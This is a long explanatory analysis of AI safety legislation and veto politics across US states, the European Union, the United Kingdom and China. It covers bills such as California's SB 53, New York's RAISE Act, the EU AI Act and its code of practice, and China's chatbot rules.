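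| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Yes | No |
| New supervisory board | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The bills differed most on liability. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, SB 1047 could have made a developer pay damages if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. Under SB 53, a developer pays a fine if it fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The cheapest model covered by SB 1047 would have cost $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation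 would have been at least $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Three campaign groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it, as did OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

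Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well, this time with the Secure AI Project. Unions and Anthropic supported it. Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless legislators made further changes. OpenAI was not on the list of registered opponents.

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and wanted rules based on more evidence. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

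When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he said it would protect the public and build trust while helping the AI industry grow (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). He also called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What changed in a year?

Newsom's objection to size thresholds cannot explain why he signed the second bill. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, which focused it even more on large companies. He signed it even though trade groups had pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Leicht had already suggested in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the reasons in the veto message might be politically convenient rather than the real ones.

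SB 53 also left out the earlier bill's liability for disasters, its ban on releasing risky models and its new board. Shortly before the final votes, legislators weakened SB 53 further to answer its opponents. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The coalition also changed, with Anthropic supporting SB 53. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" and that, without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Support from a frontier developer made it harder to argue that the bill would damage the industry.

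Newsom had also become partly responsible for the proposal. After vetoing SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel to SB 1047, meant to turn those recommendations into law. Vetoing SB 53 would have meant rejecting much of the advice he had asked for.

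The California legislature's position changed less than the governor's. Both bills passed comfortably, with almost identical Senate votes. Overriding the 2024 veto would have taken 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, six more than SB 1047 received, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

A single pair of bills cannot show which change was decisive. The content, the coalition and the governor's involvement changed together, and each affected the others. Anthropic, for example, may have supported SB 53 because it was weaker. National politics had also changed, with the US Senate voting against a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Separating the causes would require other cases, such as a strict bill that a frontier developer supported or a weak one that every developer opposed.

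### What New York's governor removed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whom the AI industry's election network later targeted. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, took nearly all the time she had to decide on it, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Governor Hochul formally received the RAISE Act in December and had ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign it, veto it or sign it on such a condition (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto unless the sponsors replaced the whole text with California's law (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After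 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

| | Legislature's version, June 2025 | SB 53, Hochul's opening offer | Law in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the full duties | Spending on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Release of unsafe models | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

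Hochul's changes also removed the duty to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. The revenue test matters because some developers spend billions of investors' dollars while earning very little. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the original test would have covered these companies, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues.

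The sponsors did win some concessions. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which applies even if a company only reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also secured more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee developers. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

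Governor Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Industry lobbyists had argued instead that state laws should match so that companies know what to expect (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The lobbyists' argument may better explain the 15-day deadline in her offer, since a 72-hour deadline is no less specific.

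Chapter amendments reverse the usual roles in veto bargaining by letting the governor, not the legislators, make the final offer. Gounardes and Bores preferred a version of SB 53 to no law, so the threat of a veto gave Hochul a great deal of power over the text. But she also had reasons to want a law, which probably gave the sponsors some room to bargain. After signing, she boasted that New York was "setting the national standard", which she could not have done after a veto.

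### How Illinois got audits

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It copies much of the California and New York laws but adds the first state requirement for annual independent audits. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The rules also cover auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. New York initially passed a similar provision, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but Davis Wright Tremaine finds no audit requirement in New York's current law.

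OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet objected to the bill's audit requirement because private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. TechNet had also been among the groups resisting SB 53 when California dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois kept its requirement.

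OpenAI's support is surprising, since its president was financing a campaign network that fought state rules. The company would have preferred a federal law, but its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". A third law much like the first two adds little to a company's costs compared with what a very different one could add.

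The audits are also limited, because auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could keep all its promises and still release a risky model. He called the law a huge step forward but wanted outside experts to judge whether models are ready for release.

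Illinois's SB 315 includes audits and still won the support of major developers and the governor's signature, so audits alone probably did not cause California's SB 1047 to fail. SB 315 is weaker evidence on the effect of including liability or a ban on risky releases, because it has neither.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, well before the other three states, but no company has had to comply with it. SB 205 would have required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as hiring, loans and housing. Soon after Governor Jared Polis signed it, he, its main sponsor and the attorney general promised to revise it because of concerns in the technology industry.

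Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, its sponsors announced a deal to revise it, but business and technology groups rejected the terms. The legislature then postponed the start to 30 June 2026, as The Sum & Substance reports in *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement. The state's attorney general had agreed to this because legislators were about to rewrite the law, according to LexBlog.

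The replacement, SB 189, passed in under two weeks, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor, said that "everybody lost and everybody won". The bill drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Organisations instead have to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, and give them a chance to appeal.

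The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it may have little effect at first. According to LawFuel, the suspension also covers the new law and will last until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has not yet filed. In October the detailed rules were still in draft. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", while the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

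Colorado's law had many more potential losers than the frontier laws. The Miami Herald lists hospitals, schools, venture capitalists and AI firms among the groups that fought over it, and says they were powerful enough to sink lawmakers' plans. A law that applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million gives hospitals and schools little reason to lobby. Polis also supported state regulation reluctantly. He publicly backed the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

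It is not yet clear how well the frontier laws will be implemented. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised annual summaries of incident reports. These should show whether developers are reporting anything, although a low number of reports could mean either few incidents or poor compliance.

### Why states can act sooner

An ordinary bill in these states needs only a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, while most bills in Congress need 60% of the Senate. The frontier laws passed by such large margins that this difference did not decide the outcome, but a lower threshold gives a minority less power to demand changes or delay a vote.

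Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all four states. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cite such one-party control as a reason states have shaped so much of American AI policy. One-party control helped most with getting bills to a vote. Leaders are less likely to keep a bill off the floor, as US House leaders did, when its sponsor belongs to their own party.

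Even under one-party control, Governors Newsom and Hochul both resisted bills that their own party had passed. The governor is often the last person who must approve a bill, so supporters and lobbyists can concentrate on one decision. This makes state politics faster, but the result depends heavily on one person's priorities.

States can also copy one another. Illinois legislators started with language that two other states had already enacted and that companies were preparing to follow, which let them concentrate on a few additions. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, so their rules affect developers well beyond their borders.

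Copying another state's law can make a bill weaker, as when New York Governor Kathy Hochul used California's SB 53 to weaken the RAISE Act. A modest first law can also block a stricter one in the same legislature, but it does not do so in other states. Illinois had no frontier AI law, so its legislators were comparing SB 315 with having no state law on the subject.

Finally, because there are 50 states, at least one may pass a frontier law even if each is unlikely to. If each state had a 5% chance of passing one in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Congress, with the same 5% chance, would usually not pass one. The 92% figure is only an illustration, since states influence one another, but a few state laws do not prove that the typical state is much more willing to regulate than Congress.

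### How much have the states achieved?

Most state AI bills fail. Hatz and colleagues report that 14 of the 191 introduced in 2023, or about 7%, became law. Most were much narrower than a frontier safety law, covering subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising or the government's own use of AI. By 2026 only three states had passed frontier safety laws, and Democrats ran all three. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* notes that broader state AI laws have struggled against resistance from business and discouragement from the federal government.

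A failed bill can still help a later one pass. After the 2024 veto, Leicht expected opponents of regulation everywhere to cite California's decision, and thought that computing thresholds had become "politically damaged". He was too pessimistic about the thresholds, which all three frontier laws use. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum was more accurate at the time, predicting that other states would copy SB 1047 or try something similar (ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). But Leicht also expected later bills to meet better-organised opposition, and the industry's election spending in 2026 supports that prediction.

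States have also passed some kinds of measures more readily than others. Three have mandated safety frameworks and incident reporting, and one has mandated audits. None has passed a frontier law that requires approval before release or makes developers pay for disasters. The measures rank in the same order of difficulty in Congress. Having fewer veto players has helped states pass measures that large developers can accept, but it has not yet overcome resistance to the ones they fear most.

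## Who can block or weaken AI safety rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

A European Union law needs the agreement of more people than a law in any American state, yet the EU has put duties on frontier developers and backed them with far larger fines than the states have. The United Kingdom's government has a big majority and can pass almost any bill it wants, but it has put off a frontier AI law since 2024. Much of the difference comes from who decides what legislators vote on (the agenda-setter) and what that person or body wants.

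### How an EU law passes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose a law before anyone can vote on it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 member governments, must then agree on the same text. Parliament usually decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a "qualified majority", which means that at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), containing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

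States can block a law by preventing it from meeting either condition. Any 13 countries can do this, however small their populations, because the remaining 14 are too few to pass it. A smaller group needs at least four members with more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47%, but they still need a fourth country, which could be as small as Malta, with little more than half a million people.

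In practice, negotiators from the three institutions settle most laws in private meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal it no longer wants to pursue. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement. Neither Parliament nor the Council had voted the measure down. (A separate revision of product liability law, which does cover software, applies from 9 December 2026.)

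### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft regulated AI by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

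Large American companies had been lobbying against such a chapter since before ChatGPT was released. They wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose, and OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In June 2023, Parliament instead voted to make developers of what it called foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

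By October the negotiators were close to a two-tier deal, with light duties for every model and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for the models themselves, and Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting. The three governments then circulated a short paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about their models and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code.

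Two young companies help to explain this. Mistral was founded in Paris that spring, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. Its chief executive argued that the Act should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced a funding package of more than $500 million from backers that included Bosch and SAP. Each was its government's best hope of a national competitor to OpenAI. Both were tiny compared with the American firms, but unlike those firms, each had a home government that voted in the Council and regarded the company's success as its own.

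The three governments could delay the talks but not dictate the outcome. They needed a fourth state to block the Act, and blocking it would have meant losing the rest of a law that they broadly supported. Parliament would not accept an Act that left out the models behind ChatGPT. Both sides also faced a deadline, because a new Parliament would have taken over the negotiations after the European elections of June 2024.

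The compromise of December 2023 kept two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. When the negotiators chose that number, it probably covered only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, so Mistral escaped the stricter tier for the time being. The three governments also got their codes, but as a way to comply with binding duties instead of a replacement for them.

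The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46. In between, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This annoyed members of Parliament who had been told that lighter rules would protect an independent European champion. The investment was small, but the case is relevant to mapping interests because a start-up's lobbying may also help a much larger company without the start-up's supporters in government knowing it.

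### Who wrote the code, and who signed it?

The Act sets broad duties for developers of powerful models and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it from September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's vetoed bill, led part of the work on safety.

This gave the industry a second chance to influence the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year in 2025, a third more than in 2023. The Trump administration also pressed the Commission to abandon the code. The experts missed their May 2025 deadline and published the final version on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

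The code's safety chapter still covers chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers of the most powerful models must write a safety framework, report on each model's risks, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but it still has to comply with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't has to persuade the Commission by other means and can expect more questions. This probably explains why so many companies signed, including several that had lobbied to weaken the code.

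The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models during the rules' first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Whether companies fear these fines will depend on the Commission's willingness to impose them on American firms while the US government objects.

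### The digital omnibus

The high-risk rules have fared worse. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies needed. A 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had made "simplification" a priority in Brussels. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay for high-risk uses only, in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

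The omnibus took seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with three years for the original Act. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, describes as weakening some rules for industry and delaying them considerably. Parliament approved it in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June.

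The table shows where the main rules stand in December 2026. The new dates come from Şeker (2026), *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*.

| Rule | Position |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone systems | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
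| High-risk AI built into products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | New; applies from December 2026 |

The omnibus postponed duties on employers, banks and manufacturers but kept those on OpenAI and Google on schedule, so it is misleading to say that the EU has delayed its AI Act when the subject is frontier safety. One likely reason is that the argument for delay was weaker for frontier models, because the code had already supplied the missing detail and most large developers had agreed to follow it. The high-risk rules also affect far more companies, many of them European, and Colorado's experience with a similar law suggests that this creates a lot of opposition.

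Sources disagree about how much the omnibus changed. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly delayed the Act's duties. If those duties begin in December 2027 much as written, she will have been right. But a company that has won one postponement has good reason to ask for another, and less reason to spend money on compliance until it knows whether it will get one.

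The omnibus also complicates the usual claim that a law with many veto players behind it is hard to undo. A single government or party could not have reopened the Act, but the Commission could, and once it did, most governments and a majority in Parliament were willing to agree. They also faced a deadline, because without the omnibus the high-risk duties would have started automatically that August and would have had to be enforced without finished standards.

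### Britain's missing bill

A British government faces few of these obstacles. It controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons and, with a majority, can usually win votes there. The House of Lords can amend a bill and delay it for about a year, but cannot normally stop it. Labour promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto and won more than 400 of the 650 Commons seats that July, but it has not introduced a bill to do this.

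The simplest explanation ministers have given is a lack of parliamentary time, which mostly shows that they cared more about other things. Bills do compete for time, but a government that wanted this one could have found room in two and a half years, as it did for a data bill and a cybersecurity bill.

Copyright is a better explanation, at least for 2025. In late 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected, and the Lords repeatedly amended the data bill to protect them, holding it up for weeks. A dedicated AI bill would have given the same peers another chance to add those protections. By June 2025 ministers were talking about a single, broader bill covering both safety and copyright, which tied a measure affecting a handful of companies to a bitter dispute.

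Copyright has since become an argument for having no bill. At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that training a frontier language model in Britain was already illegal under copyright law, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or license, and those that copy without permission are more likely to be sued than prosecuted. Even if Narayan were right, a British ban on training would not affect the models that people in Britain use, which are trained in California.

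Relations with Washington also mattered. In February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Reports followed that ministers had delayed the bill to avoid a clash with Trump's administration. But they had already left it out of their first legislative programme in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and had an executive order on AI safety in place, so American pressure may have prolonged the delay but did not start it.

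The pursuit of economic growth is the motive that fits the whole period. Labour had staked its reputation on reviving a weak economy, and in January 2025 it adopted a plan to attract data centres and spread the use of AI. A bill on frontier AI risked putting off investors and offered little in return, and no MP would lose their seat because it was late.

### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

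The latest argument against regulation is that Britain depends on foreign technology. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*, reports his fear of a situation in which Britain regulated and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worry that the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

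The second worry has some basis. The institute tests models because companies let it, and in October Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" that access, which suggests it was not secure. But the institute's reliance on companies' permission also supports the other side. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

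Figures on delayed releases give a rough idea of the wider risk. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules. If the AI Act explained the entire gap between the UK and the EU, which is unlikely, it would have affected about 4% of releases. The comparison may understate the risk to Britain of regulating, because the EU has more than six times as many people and companies will put up with more to sell there.

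The content of the law matters at least as much. A British law requiring the same documents and incident reports as California and the EU would add little to large developers' costs. Reynolds's argument is strongest against a duty to pass a British test before release, which would be new. It is much less convincing as a reason to have no law at all.

Pressure for an AI safety bill has grown in the United Kingdom, but none of the people applying it can make the government introduce one. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September 2026 for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems. In November the Commons committee, which has seven Labour members out of eleven, listed ten gaps in British safety rules, including incident reporting, liability and the power to halt a release. The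 head of MI6 has said that testing before release should become normal.

### New powers in a cybersecurity bill

Ministers have nonetheless been seeking some powers of their own. On 12 October Narayan said that the government was considering how to add AI risks, including loss of control, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the Lords. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

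Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith, who is critical of the clause, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The power could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on the developer's model. The two accounts are compatible, because a broad clause can have very little effect until ministers write the regulations.

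The bill had not become law by early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

A government can consistently reject an AI law while asking for powers over AI developers, because ministers would decide when to use these powers and against whom. A frontier bill would probably create a regulator and duties that ministers could not quietly set aside. Trump has shown a similar preference for oversight that he controls. The amendment also shows that the British system can move much faster than the EU's, since it took only a week to go from a ministerial statement to a draft clause.

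### Why the agenda-setter matters

The EU legislated on AI first, although an analyst counting veto players would have expected the UK to do so. Counting veto players shows which proposals could pass, but not whether anyone will make one.

Suppose current law is at 1 on an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10. If the British cabinet is content with 1, it will propose nothing, even if most members of Parliament would vote for a 5. If the Commission wants a 6, and the most reluctant government whose vote it needs would accept anything up to 7, the EU can pass a law even though many more people have to agree to it.

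The European Commission usually has reasons to propose laws. It has a small budget for its size and no police or army, so law-making is its main source of influence. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised AI legislation when she took office in 2019. Besides legislating, a British cabinet can spend money, seek investors and negotiate with Washington, and a new law may hinder all three.

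Agenda-setters have less control over a bill once it is introduced. Lawmakers added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and the omnibus's ban on AI-made sexual images to the Commission's original proposals. This gives a cautious government another reason to avoid introducing a bill, and the British fear that copyright would dominate the debate on an AI bill was well founded.

Two cases are weak evidence, and timing may explain some of the difference. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when few companies had billions of dollars at stake in general-purpose models and the US government was not threatening retaliation. It might not have proposed the Act in 2025, when it was already cutting back its own rules. But the law existed by then, and removing the duties on frontier models required the same majorities that had passed them.

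Campaigners in Brussels have the most influence before the Commission publishes a proposal, including a proposal to amend an existing law. In London, persuading the prime minister, Andy Burnham, may achieve more than winning over another hundred backbenchers. Burnham took office in 2026 and wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote a global code on AI. That could lead him to legislate at home so that he has something to show other governments, or it could give him a reason to wait for them. After Reynolds's remarks, the chance of a dedicated frontier AI law by the end of 2027 is probably no better than 15%. Ministers are more likely to add new duties through the cybersecurity bill, where they can do so without opening a wider debate.

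## How are AI safety rules decided in China, and could governments agree on common limits?

China's top leaders can impose almost any AI rule, because no court, opposition party or independent legislature can stop them. But they leave most of the detail to ministries with conflicting aims, which bargain with one another. So far this has produced strict control over the content of public chatbots and mostly voluntary guidance on the most serious risks from frontier models.

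The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. A binding limit on AI development is much less likely, because it would have to satisfy powerful people in both countries and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying.

### Who takes part

| Actor | Role | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership under Xi Jinping | Sets priorities and can overrule everyone else | Political control and national strength |
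| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Drafts most of the binding AI rules | Control of online information |
| Industry, science and planning ministries | Sign joint rules and support the industry | Growth and technological progress |
| Local governments | Pay subsidies, run pilots and pass local AI laws | Investment and jobs |
| Standards bodies, chiefly a committee called TC260 | Turn general duties into technical tests | Requirements that companies can meet |
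| Companies | Supply expertise and lobby | Cost and freedom to launch products |
| Academic advisers | Suggest ideas and draft model laws | Varies, from workers' rights to loss of control |

The last column describes each agency's concerns only roughly, and an agency can have several. The science ministry, for example, both promotes AI research and oversees its ethics.

Local governments can influence national policy by testing rules first. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI began as local experiments and became national standards.

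### From public worry to regulation

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is the most detailed account of the process. Sheehan traced each part of finished regulations back to its origin. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event or new technology creates a problem, and Party ideology determines how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then debate what to do, and the bureaucracy writes the rule. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

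The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's anger at ByteDance in 2017. The company's news apps let software choose what people read, which weakened the Party's control over public debate. While officials were working on the rule, journalists and academics documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous work, and the final text included protections for those workers. Outsiders were able to influence a measure about censorship because the problem they raised did not threaten the Party.

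Companies can also influence the wording of regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that regulators alarmed by face-swap videos took stopgap measures while they asked policy analysts and technical organisations to study the options. During this period, Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a neutral substitute for "deepfakes". The CAC used the term in its 2022 regulation, which it completed five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

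### How the CAC's chatbot rules became weaker

ChatGPT made that regulation look inadequate, so the CAC published a new draft on 11 April 2023. The final version, the Interim Measures for generative AI, followed in July and took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
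| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem promptly, for example by retraining |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No amount of its own; existing laws apply |
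| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Unchanged |

The draft's accuracy requirements were almost impossible to meet, because language models train on huge amounts of internet text and sometimes invent facts. Sheehan reports that scholars, companies and policymakers debated how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry. Several of the changes to the draft directly address that concern.

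The economic ministries probably pressed for changes as well. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text, including those responsible for planning, industry and science. On 28 April, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, the Party's Politburo called for attention to both the development of general-purpose AI and its risks, a statement the draft's critics could quote.

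None of this shows which group was decisive, because the public debate, the extra signatures and the Politburo's statement all came within three months, and the ministries negotiated in private. But the critics won changes on cost and technical feasibility, where the Party had reasons to listen, and none on political content.

### Swings between leniency and crackdowns

A rule's text is a poor guide to how strictly Chinese officials will enforce it. In her 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why China's regulation of technology companies tends to swing between extremes. When leaders want growth, regulators hold back for fear of obstructing it, and bad news is slow to reach the leaders. Once leaders see a crisis, agencies compete to show their loyalty and go too far. This frightens investors, and the leaders call for restraint.

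In November 2020, for example, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. By 2022 the economy was weak and leaders were promising to support technology companies again. In December 2023 a draft rule on spending in video games cut the value of two companies by as much as $80 billion in a day. The regulator removed the draft from its website a month later.

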